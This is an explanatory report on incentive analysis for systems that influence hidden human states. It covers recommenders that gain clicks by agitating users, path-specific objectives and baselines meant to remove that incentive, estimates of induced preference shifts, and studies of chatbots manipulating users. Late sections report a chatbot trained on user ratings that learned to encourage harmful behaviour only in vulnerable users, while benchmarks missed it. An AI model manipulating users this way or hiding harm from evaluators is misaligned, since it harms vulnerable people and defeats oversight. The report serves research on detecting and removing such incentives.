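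Prior knowledge can sometimes replace an observation. In another of their examples, the aim is to learn how much a child likes four story features from her ratings of stories. Four suitable stories are enough. If we already know that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three are enough, but the result then depends on that generalisation holding for this child.

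Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs in such detail. They prove that a substitute model is enough if it leaves no ambiguity of its own and "covers" the true model, meaning that it can reproduce every pairing of true worth and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, though this is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper. It isn't obvious how to check that a substitute covers beliefs nobody has measured. The check would matter most for a system that is learning to hide its mistakes, because such a system keeps producing new kinds of behaviour for evaluators to misread.

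### Settling a decision with a range

An analyst who can't calculate an effect exactly may still be able to narrow its range. In the agitation example, if the data include only posts and clicks, the indirect effect is 0.60 minus an unobserved click rate. That rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the effect lies between −0.40 and 0.60, and the analyst can't tell whether it is positive or negative.

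Now add the question "Do you feel agitated?", with unknown accuracy. Let *s* be the share of agitated users who say yes and *f* the share of calm users who do. Leaving these open in the earlier correction gives

$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{0.28 \times 0.0504}{(0.52 - f)(s - 0.52)},$$

where 0.28 is the difference in yes answers between the two kinds of post and 0.0504 is the covariance of yes answers and clicks after political posts.

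The result is smallest when the question is perfectly accurate (*s* = 1 and *f* = 0), where it equals the naive 0.057. Errors of this kind can only make the measured effect smaller than the true one, so the naive figure is a minimum for the true effect.

The indirect effect also has a maximum, because a very inaccurate question could not have produced these answers. Of the users who clicked on political posts, 60.4 per cent said yes, so agitated users must say yes at least that often. Of the users who didn't click on apolitical posts, 17.8 per cent said yes, so calm users can't say yes more often than that. At those limits the indirect effect is 0.49.

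The range from 0.057 to 0.49 is wide, but it excludes zero. Political posts are also the optimal choice, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on agitation and gains by agitating people. To determine the sign, it is enough to know that political posts increase yes answers and that, among people who saw the same kind of post, those who say yes click more.

Whether this is enough depends on the decision. A company that has promised to redesign any recommender that gains more than 0.05 clicks per post through agitation already knows it must redesign this one. If its limit is 0.20, it needs to know more about the question. If a laboratory study found that *s* is between 0.75 and 0.90 and *f* is between 0.05 and 0.15, the indirect effect would be between 0.079 and 0.166, and the recommender would pass. Only a limit inside that range, such as 0.10, would then justify paying for a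 better measurement. With real data, sampling error would widen all these ranges.

The minimum of 0.057 also depends on the posts not changing how people answer. If political posts could raise the share of yes answers by up to 0.10 without changing anyone's mood, as little as 0.18 of the 0.28 may reflect a real change in mood, and the minimum would fall to 0.036. The company with the limit of 0.05 could then no longer be sure that it has to redesign. If the posts could account for the whole 0.28 in this way, the minimum would be zero, and the survey would not show that there was an incentive.

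## Does removing the incentive require measuring the hidden state?

Designers can remove an instrumental control incentive on a hidden state without measuring the state. They only have to compute the reward so that the system cannot change it by influencing the state. But they need measurements to make the new reward favour the right actions and to find out whether the system still changes people as a side effect.

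### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues' redesigned recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks, which removes the path from posts through the influenced opinion to the reward. The system still has an incentive to influence predicted clicks, so it has a reason to choose posts that suit the user.

A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), a critique of the redesign, gives an example in which the redesign changes the system's behaviour. The system chooses five posts in advance and shows them one at a time, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. A cat post always has a 50 per cent chance of a click. The first panda post has only a 40 per cent chance, but anyone who clicks it grows fond of pandas and clicks every later panda post.

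Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 5 × 0.4 = 2. The ordinary recommender therefore shows pandas. The redesigned one scores every panda post at the original 40 per cent, which gives the panda series 0.66 predicted clicks, so it shows cats.

### Where the predictor gets its data

The predictor can learn the 40 per cent figure from posts shown individually, so nobody has to measure how fond users are of pandas. In the first version of the proposal, Carey and colleagues suggested either showing each user one post or using a model that treats posts as independent.

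Ordinary logs would give a different figure. Suppose 1,000 users see the first post in the panda series and 400 click it. Those 400 then see four more posts and click them all. The logs contain 2,600 offers and 2,000 clicks, a click rate of 77 per cent. A predictor trained on these logs without any record of what users saw earlier would score every panda post at 77 per cent, and the redesigned system would go back to showing pandas.

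The causal influence diagram looks the same whichever data the company uses. To show the difference, Kenton and colleagues add a second node for each variable, which represents the rule connecting that variable to its parents. If the predictor learns from ordinary logs, the added nodes form a path:

how posts change users → how the predictor scores posts → the system's policy

The path means that the system's policy depends on how posts change users. If panda posts stopped making people fond of pandas, the logged click rate would be 40 per cent, and the retrained system would switch to cats. Kenton and colleagues regard this dependence as a sign that the system influences users in a goal-directed way. A system whose predictor learned only from first offers would show cats whether or not panda posts had that effect.

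Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably had the second kind of predictor in mind, but conclude that analysts can trust graphical incentive analysis only when no rule other than the agent's own policy depends on another rule. A company can satisfy this condition at launch and violate it later by retraining the predictor on users whom the system has already influenced. It could freeze the predictor instead, but then the predictor would not be updated for new topics or for users whose interests have changed for other reasons.

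Clean data are also scarce. The commenter with the panda example argues that posts are not independent in practice. Learning from only one post per user would work, according to the commenter, but would leave so little data that recommendations might become much worse. A single user's past clicks are too few to model that person's original opinions accurately, so platforms pool clicks from many users. Pooling makes it hard to separate the opinions users held before seeing the posts from the opinions the posts gave them.

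Showing posts one at a time also excludes only the influence of *earlier* posts. In the recommender with *b* = 0.3, where agitation makes people more likely to click, new users who see a single political post still click on it at a rate of 0.60, and 0.12 of this comes from the agitation that the same post causes. A predictor trained on these clicks would still reward the system for agitating people. The designers need the nested counterfactual, 0.48, which they can't determine from click data alone.

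### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues turn the redesign into a general method. They start by noting that a reward for something like a user's preferences is hard to write, because the designer would have to decide which preferences people ought to have. They call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it.

They give several reasons why a reward may be hard to specify:

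- No defensible ranking of the possible values may exist, as with political views.
- A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it.
- The delicate part may be the mechanism that computes the reward, in which case an agent that tampered with it could also disable the penalty for tampering.
- The law may forbid the reward, as it might for a trading system paid to move a market price.
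- The designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to political consequences.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward formula does not remove the incentive to influence it, because the state may still affect something in the formula, such as clicks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the environment at each step into a delicate part *Z* and a robust part *S*, and change how training scores actions.

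### The path-specific objective

The designers first choose a default action $\bar a$. To score another action *a*, they let it affect everything except the delicate state, which develops as it would have done under the default. The score is

$$U_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy they assume for later actions. This is the same kind of nested counterfactual that defines the incentive, now used as a training objective.

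In the invented example used to define the incentive, political posts have a click rate of 0.6 among agitated users and 0.3 among calm ones. Apolitical posts have a click rate of 0.4. Ordinary training favours political posts because they agitate everyone who sees them, which raises their click rate to 0.6. If the default is an apolitical post, the path-specific objective scores both kinds of post by their click rates among calm users, so it favours apolitical posts.

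The proof that this removes the incentive has two steps. The first concerns a reduced graph, which omits every arrow into the delicate state from the current action, later actions and the robust state they affect. This graph has no directed path from the current action to the delicate state, so the theorem of Everitt and colleagues rules out an instrumental control incentive on that state.

The second step shows that the new objective is ordinary utility in a model with the reduced graph. Pearl defined a path-specific effect by modifying the original model so that variables respond to the new action along the arrows the analyst keeps, while the omitted arrows carry the values they would have carried under the default action. Since every omitted arrow leads into the delicate state, that state takes its default value $Z_{\bar a}$ and everything else responds to *a*. The path-specific effect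 also subtracts the utility of the default action, which is the same for every *a* and so does not change which action is best. An agent that is optimal for the new objective is therefore optimal for ordinary utility in the modified model, where it has no incentive over the delicate state.

The modified model is used only for scoring. The deployed system's posts still reach real users and can still change their opinions.

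### Three baselines

To compute the objective, designers need a value for the delicate state under the default. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to choose one. A music service could apply them to a teenager's taste a year from now:

| Baseline | Value assumed for the delicate state | Teenager's taste in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What it would become under a trusted default policy | What it would be after a year of randomly chosen songs |
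| State | What it would become by a rule describing its usual development | What people of that age usually come to like |
| Fixed | Its current value | What the teenager likes now |

The policy baseline is the most principled, but it requires simulating how the person would have developed. The state baseline requires knowing how tastes usually change. The fixed baseline requires only a record of the current taste and suits states that change little. Farquhar and colleagues classify the redesigned recommender as a fixed baseline because its model of the user is frozen at the original preferences.

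An inaccurate baseline still removes the incentive, as long as it does not depend on the agent's action or on anything the action affects. The agent cannot raise its score by changing a value it has no influence over.

Removing the incentive is therefore much easier than scoring posts correctly. Suppose the designers in the political example guess that half of all users would be agitated under the default, when none would be. The political post then scores 0.45, halfway between 0.3 and 0.6, and the apolitical post still scores 0.4. The system shows political posts and agitates every user, just as it did under ordinary training. It has no incentive to agitate anyone, because no post could change the assumed half, but the users are no better off. Any guess above one third has the same result.

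A baseline can also come to depend on the system unintentionally. If a company estimates this year's baseline from last year's users, and last year's posts agitated many of them, the new baseline will include a lot of agitation. Political posts will then score higher, and the system will agitate people again. This restores a path through retraining, like the one Kenton and colleagues describe for the click predictor. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the baseline must not depend on the current policy, but the reason they give is that the usual proofs that training converges would not apply if it did.

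### Several steps at once

For a single step, accurate measurements of the hidden state would let designers calculate the objective correctly, if the diagram's independence assumptions hold. For longer interactions, even perfect measurements may not be enough. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl on when experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect. This happens when the action affects a variable *W* that affects the outcome both along a path that the objective counts and along one that it excludes. In an interaction of several steps, the robust state after the first step is such a variable.

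Suppose *W* is whether a user is still on the site after the first post. Half the users stay after the new post, and half stay after the default post. Everyone who stays changes their opinion, and everyone who leaves keeps the old one. Only users who are still on the site and have changed their opinion click a later link.

To score the new post, the designers need users to be present or absent as they would be after the new post, but to hold the opinion they would have after the default. Two populations give opposite answers:

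| Who stays | Score of the new post |
|---|---|
| The same users after either post | 0.5 |
| After the new post, exactly the users who would have left after the default | 0 |

In the first population, everyone who stays after the new post would also have stayed, and changed their opinion, after the default, while in the second, none of those who stay after the new post would have stayed after the default. Experiments give the same results in both populations because half the users stay after each post and all who stay change their opinion. Even knowing everyone's opinion at every moment would not let a researcher tell the populations apart, because that would require seeing how the same user reacted to each post as the first one.

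A simulation avoids this difficulty because its designers can replay the same user with a different first post. They can also assume that a user's two possible reactions are independent, which would give a score of 0.25. For real users, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that milder assumptions may sometimes yield bounds. In this example, the data only narrow the score to between 0 and 0.5. The designers could use any score in that range without bringing the incentive back, but they would not know whether they had ranked the posts correctly.

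### A blocked path and a simulated platform

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two artificial settings. In the first, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

The researchers used a fixed baseline, which scores every action as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person then gains nothing, because the short path remains blocked for the purpose of scoring. To check the results, they also calculated what each agent would earn if pushing carried a penalty of 11:

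| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific objective | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific objective, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short path if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

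The last agent sometimes pushes the person by accident and then uses the open path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent is adapting to a change it did not intend. The experiment confirms the logic of the method, but it avoids the problem of hidden states, because the person's position is visible and the designers know the reward for every combination of position and action.

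The second setting is a simulated platform that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A table gives each user type's chance of clicking on each article type. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and users grow more interested in the types of article they see. Neural networks learn to recommend articles, and every 10 steps copies of the best networks replace the worst. Without intervention, this process gradually favours users with predictable tastes and makes their tastes even more predictable.

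Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they thought a platform may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They replaced current preferences with baseline preferences in the score used to choose which networks to copy. The fixed baseline kept the starting preferences. The policy baseline simulated preferences under random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite kind of article grows slightly at each step.

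They ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline was slightly more effective than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. An older remedy, which moves networks between groups of users so that no network can benefit from changes it caused, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it. The remedy made the networks more accurate, and accurate networks show users more of what they already like.

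None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the incentive added to the drift and that removing it leaves some drift in place.

The researchers could apply the baselines because the simulation stores every preference as a number, which no real platform can do for its users. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires designers to observe at least part of the delicate state, and that this can be hard for psychological states such as beliefs. If the agent can't observe part of the state, the designers have to know it.

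### When side effects are harmless

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being fumbled with or used as a mallet.

The simulated users were not stable in this sense, and neither are the users of the recommender with *b* = 0.3. If the default is an apolitical post, the path-specific objective scores political posts at 0.48 and apolitical posts at 0.46, because political posts have 0.02 more direct appeal. The method removes an incentive worth 0.12 clicks per post, but the system still shows political posts and agitates 60 per cent of its users, as before.

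A single example can show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that one is stable. They call the question "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. That argument is less reassuring when a platform pushes millions of people in the same direction. They also describe a user who would be radicalised by the content they find most interesting, so a recommender could harm that user just by recommending what interests them most.

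A designer can remove the incentive without measuring the hidden state, but needs at least an indicator of it to check whether the removal was enough. That check involves finding out whether real users are stable, by comparing their beliefs or moods with and without the system. Methods that penalise a system for shifting users' preferences need an estimate of the state earlier, during training.

### The sword and the mace

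Armstrong and Gorman raise a different objection, about how a system learns to make the counterfactual prediction. Their example is a mobile game that tries to sell expensive weapons. The system matches a new player with a stronger opponent, and the player loses, attributes the loss to the opponent's weapon, and buys one. To stop this, the designers reward the system for the purchases it would expect if the player still ranked the weapons as before the match. Armstrong and Gorman note that the system first needs to measure or estimate that ranking.

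The match also teaches the player how to use the opponent's weapon, and this knowledge affects purchases. The counterfactual has to restore the old ranking but leave the new knowledge in place. The weapons on offer determine whether the system can learn what such a player would buy. In both cases below, the player starts by believing, correctly, that the plain longsword and the flashy weapon are equally good.

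| Weapons on offer | Opponent uses | Player learns about | Player now prefers | Player buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two swords | Longsword | Swords | Neither | Longsword, because it is cheaper |
| Two swords | Flashy sword | Swords | Flashy sword | Flashy sword |
| Sword and mace | Longsword | Swords | Neither | Longsword, because it is cheaper |
| Sword and mace | Flashy mace | Maces | Flashy mace | Flashy mace |

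With two swords, the redesign works. The system has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned about swords but still preferred neither weapon. The first row contains such players, and they buy the longsword. The system therefore predicts the same income from either opponent and has no incentive to choose the flashy sword, though it may still do so by chance.

When the weapons are a sword and a mace, the system has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned about maces but still preferred neither weapon. The data contain no such player, so they are equally consistent with a model in which the player's ranking decides the purchase and one in which the player's knowledge does. Under the first model, the system predicts that this player would buy the longsword, and the redesign works as intended. Under the second, it predicts that the player would buy a mace, and it keeps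 matching new players with opponents who use maces. The data have the same gap when political posts agitate every user, because no user who has seen a political post is then calm.

Armstrong and Gorman expect problems whenever the hidden state and the other variables carry information about each other. A few unusual players might supply the missing combination, but their behavior could be a poor predictor of everyone else's. In one of their examples, an artist never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then choose opponents for all players based on what this artist did.

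Carey and colleagues recognised part of the difficulty in the 2020 paper that Armstrong and Gorman criticise. They wrote that the absence of an incentive is meaningful in practice only if no variable acts as a "proxy" for another. In the mace example, knowledge of maces is a proxy for an inflated opinion of maces.

### What the exchange settled

In the comments, the incentive researchers agreed that a system without a control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They said the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals, and that they had renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. The rejoinder was that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave *as if* it were specifically manipulating the variable. The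 incentive researchers accepted that there might be "some interesting subtleties" there.

The reply successfully defends the theorem. In the mace example, a system with the second model gains nothing through the player's ranking, as the graph implies. It gains through the player's knowledge, and the graph still allows an incentive over that. Another commenter observed that the critique doesn't seem to be an objection to the graphical criterion at all.

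But the rejoinder is right that "side effect" is a misleading description. An ordinary side effect would occur whether or not it was profitable. In the mace example, the system chooses the opponent who inflates the player's ranking because past players with inflated rankings bought maces, and its model attributes those sales to the players' knowledge. The redesigned system is therefore still under pressure to manipulate the player. Armstrong and Gorman constructed the example by hand and did not train a system on it, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

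A designer could collect the missing data by having some players practise with a mace against weak opponents. They might learn to use it without overrating it, in which case their purchases would show which model was right. The designer would then need to check that the players' ranking had stayed the same, which means measuring the hidden state.

The alternative is to treat more of the player's mind as delicate. The commenter with the panda example suggests treating knowledge the same way as the ranking, so that the system predicts purchases as if the match had changed neither. This needs no data on players whose knowledge and ranking diverge, but it also removes the system's incentive to choose opponents who teach the player something useful. The commenter points out that each further variable treated this way weakens the system's ability to increase purchases, and that choosing opponents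 at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

The training method in *MONA* is similarly broad. It rules out a control incentive over every later state, so the designers don't have to decide which states are delicate or find a way to measure them.

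## What have estimates of users' hidden preferences shown?

Even a recommender with no incentive to change its users' preferences may change them as a side effect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to estimate such changes before a company deploys a new recommender.

In the model, the recommender shows a list of items, the user picks one, and the user's preferences then change. If the system maximises engagement over many steps, the graph allows an instrumental control incentive on the later preferences. If the system is "myopic", counting only the current step, the graph rules out that incentive.

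### Preferences on a circle

Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users because nobody can observe a real user's preferences to check an estimate. The simulation represents each user's preference and each item as a direction on a circle. An item's engagement value for a user is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 when the directions match and −1 when they are opposite.

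The user choice model connects preferences to choices:

$$P(\text{choose } x) \propto P(x)\, e^{\beta \cos\theta_x}.$$

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of the list made up of items like *x*, and $\theta_x$ is the angle between the item and the user's preference. The number *β* measures how consistently users pick what they prefer, and at *β* = 0 they ignore their preferences.

The simulated users start with preferences around 130°. They expect future lists to resemble the current one, and their preferences drift towards ones that such lists would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory of chosen preferences. *β* varies around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and another of 4 at 270°. Users near 270° choose more consistently and provide more engagement, so a system that plans ahead has an incentive to move users there.

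The method learns only from records of lists and choices. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over their next preference. The choice model converts this distribution into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the recorded choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program repeatedly generates a list with that recommender, simulates the user's choice, and adds both to the history.

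The network has to learn how preferences change, but Carroll and colleagues gave it the choice model, including *β*. Without an assumption like this, the same choices could reflect different preferences. Suppose a user who sees equal numbers of cat and panda posts used to pick pandas 73 per cent of the time and now picks them 88 per cent of the time. If *β* has stayed at 2, the difference in value between pandas and cats has doubled from 0.5 to 1. If *β* has risen from 2 to 4, the difference is still 0.5 and the user has only become more consistent.

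Carroll and colleagues also gave the network a somewhat inaccurate choice model. Its preference estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, though they got worse as the choice model's errors grew. A wrong choice model also tended to predict choices less well, and a company could check those predictions against real users' choices. That check would not help with the pandas, because both explanations fit the choices equally well. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preference estimates can imply the same choices, and report that this caused no trouble in their experiments. But they had built the network to describe preferences on a circle, and the simulated preferences were on that circle.

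### Which changes count as safe?

Carroll and colleagues chose some preference changes that they were prepared to trust and measured how far other changes departed from them, without trying to define good preferences. One safe case is that preferences stay as they were at the start. Another is "natural preference shifts", the changes that would occur if the recommender chose items at random.

The distance from a safe course is

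$$D = \sum_t E\left[r_t(u_t) - r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\right],$$

where $r_t(u_t)$ is the value of the chosen item under the user's actual preferences and $r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})$ is its value under the safe ones. Suppose a user has moved from 130° to 270° and picks an item at 270°. Its value is 1 now, but with the original preference it would have been cos 140°, or −0.77. That step adds 1.77 to the distance.

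The penalised recommender chooses items to maximise the sum of their values under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. This penalty gives the system an incentive to keep preferences near the safe ones, whereas a path-specific objective removes the incentive to influence them. Penalising every departure from the initial preferences would produce a system that actively tries to keep people's preferences fixed, which Carroll and colleagues don't want.

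They first calculated the scores using the true rules of the simulated users:

| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

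Long-horizon training raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but it changed users' preferences so much that the items they picked had slightly negative value by their original preferences.

The myopic system moved users in the same direction, though less far. Its distance from the natural course is 5.71 − 2.01 = 3.70, compared with 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58 for the long-horizon system. The myopic system still caused 43 per cent as much of this shift, even though it lacks the incentive.

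The penalised long-horizon system has the highest total, but it was trained to maximise that total, so the result shows that the training worked. The experiment can't settle whether users were better off, because that depends on whether their initial preferences and random recommendations are good standards. The penalised myopic system did less well because a system has to look ahead to avoid a shift in users' preferences.

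### Estimated scores and true scores

A company would have to calculate these scores from estimated preferences. Carroll and colleagues checked how much difference this makes for long-horizon systems, some of which they trained on the true simulated users and some on the network's imitation of them:

| System | Trained on | True total | Estimated total | True value under natural preferences | Estimated value under natural preferences |
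|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | True users | 6.33 | 8.91 | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Penalised | True users | 16.05 | 14.87 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Unpenalised | Imitation | 3.36 | 7.17 | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Penalised | Imitation | 15.52 | 15.15 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The estimates correctly place both penalised systems well above both unpenalised ones, so a company using them to choose between the two kinds would have chosen the one with the higher true score. The estimates reverse the order of the two penalised systems, although Carroll and colleagues write that the order of the systems is preserved.

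The errors are much larger for the unpenalised systems, and some estimates have the wrong sign. The estimates also suggest that the penalty barely reduces engagement. For the systems trained on the true users, the estimated loss is 0.16, but the true loss is 2.21. A likely reason is that the network learned from recommenders whose lists were largely random, so its training data included few examples of the preferences that the unpenalised systems produced in users. If so, forecasts of this kind are least reliable for the recommenders that change people most.

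Carroll and colleagues can't guarantee that the results would carry over to real users, and they acknowledge that there is "no ground truth for human preferences". *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a study of feedback loops in recommenders, notes that tests on real platforms record real behaviour but are short and subject to the platforms' policies. Simulations can cover much longer periods, but their results depend on the assumptions built into them.

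### How much did Twitter users value a notification?

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used three days of Twitter records from millions of users to infer whether a user valued a tweet that Twitter had recommended in a notification. Their graph has arrows from this hidden value to almost every recorded behaviour, such as clicking, replying or watching a video. The graph alone doesn't show whether a click is evidence for or against value.

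Milli and colleagues used the "See less often" button as their anchor and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They trusted it because pressing it is a strong, explicit signal and usually the last thing a user does with a notification. They decided against using favourites, the more obvious choice, because people also favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

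The model starts from a probability of 0.5 that the user values the notification, and each behaviour then raises or lowers it. Milli and colleagues tried the graph with and without arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often":

| Behaviour | Probability of value, without the arrows | With the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the notification in the app | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opens it from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
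| Watches the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replies | 0.570 | 0.932 |

In the records, users were more likely to press the button after a click, probably because they first needed to find out what the tweet was. Leaving out the arrows had seemed reasonable because users can press the button without clicking or opening anything.

An invented example shows how this reverses the result. Suppose users click on 300 of the 500 notifications they value and on 200 of the 500 they don't. They press "See less often" on 40 of the 200 unwanted notifications they clicked, but on 6 of the 300 unwanted ones they didn't click. Without the arrow, the model assumes one rate of pressing for all unwanted notifications, 46 in 500, or 9.2 per cent. At that rate, 40 presses after clicks imply 40 ÷ 0.092 ≈ 435 clicks on unwanted notifications. That leaves 65 of the 500 clicks, or 13 per cent, on notifications that users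 valued, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

The graphical model also requires an estimate of how often people click on things they value. Milli and colleagues obtained one by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with those its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. If users open 5 per cent of the random notifications and 7 per cent of the chosen ones, then under these assumptions they open 9 per cent of those they value, so opening a notification is evidence that the user values it.

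An algorithm that had learned to send clickbait would produce the same difference. Milli and colleagues warn that users may click more on an algorithm's choices for reasons other than value, especially if the company has optimised it for clicks. So the finding that clicks indicate value depends on this comparison as well as the anchor.

The anchor would fail if people pressed the button on notifications they valued, perhaps because they were receiving too many. If a recommender made people more reluctant to complain, a model fitted beforehand would overestimate the value of the content the recommender sent.

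Milli and colleagues describe five kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid but tested only one, whether the results fit their expectations. This is weak support, because the same expectations had led them to add the arrows. The estimates also showed one plausible pattern that the researchers had not specified, which is that a long stay in the app is stronger evidence of value if the user came from the home screen (0.906) than if the user clicked while already in the app (0.641). Milli and colleagues suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers about what users value, which would be a more independent test.

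### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

An estimate for the average user can miss harm to a minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable, meaning they rewarded harmful encouragement. Vulnerability affects both the rating and what the chatbot learns about the user before it replies. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on vulnerability, whether half the users are vulnerable or hardly any are.

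The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that also played most of the simulated users. Training repeatedly reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or drinking. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

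A simple calculation shows why so few were enough. Let *p* be the probability that a given user is vulnerable, *G* the gain in rating if a harmful reply reaches a vulnerable user, and *L* the loss if it reaches anyone else. A harmful reply pays if

$$pG > (1-p)L.$$

If the chatbot can't tell users apart, *p* is 0.02, so the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. If it can, *p* is close to 1 for the vulnerable users, and their share of the population hardly matters.

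In the main experiment, the chatbot received a description of each user's character, which suggested that the vulnerable ones were gullible or overdependent. Williams and colleagues then varied the clues, with vulnerable users making up half the population:

| What distinguished vulnerable users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Subtle differences in their messages | It struggled after one message but had no trouble after two |
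| Nothing at the start, only their later messages | 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, and 20 per cent of those with others |
| Their favourite colour was red, and other users' was blue | It learned to target them faster than when the description called them gullible |

The chatbot learned faster from colours, possibly because it was more cautious with people identified as gullible. The colour was a proxy for vulnerability, as an applicant's high school can be for race.

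If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and the chatbot treats everyone else well, at most 2 per cent of its replies can be harmful. Standard tests may find even less harm, because their prompts may not contain the clues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues tested their chatbots for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model. When the researchers added ordinary safety data to the training, benchmark scores improved but the therapist chatbot remained harmful.

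The experiment involved no real users, so it doesn't show how many people would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter if even a small fraction would do so.

### Vulnerable users in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. A language model rated the conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. It also rated the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. More vulnerable users had riskier conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

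This is some evidence that real users' feedback could reward the kind of behaviour that Williams and colleagues simulated. It doesn't show that Claude treated vulnerable users differently from others who asked the same things, because vulnerable users may bring up riskier subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

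How well the ratings capture vulnerability is also uncertain. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. That standard is loose, since a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation the human had not rated severe.

Small error rates matter a great deal when a state is rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involved severe vulnerability, and that the model caught 90 per cent of these but wrongly flagged 0.25 per cent of the rest. It would report a rate of about one in 300, and about three-quarters of the flagged conversations would be mistakes. The link between vulnerability and risk could also be partly an artefact, because the same model judged both from the same text.

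Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely reveals what a person values. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They think their figures for actual harm are probably minimums, because people may not realise that their beliefs have changed, or may never come back to say so.

### Can a model predict choices without recovering the state?

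Preferences have no ground truth, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model which predicts behaviour well would deserve some confidence. Recent work on Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained to predict human choices, gives reasons for caution. Centaur was trained on over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological tasks. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment on Centaur, reports that the model predicted choices better than every specialised model. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) adds that this advantage extends to some tasks outside the training data, so Centaur has not simply memorised how people behave in each task.

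*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested whether Centaur could replace a human participant. In one task, the option that pays best changes partway through, and people learn to switch. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama 3.1 70B, the language model it was built from. But when Centaur made the choices itself, it failed to adapt in some runs, and the original Llama behaved more like a person.

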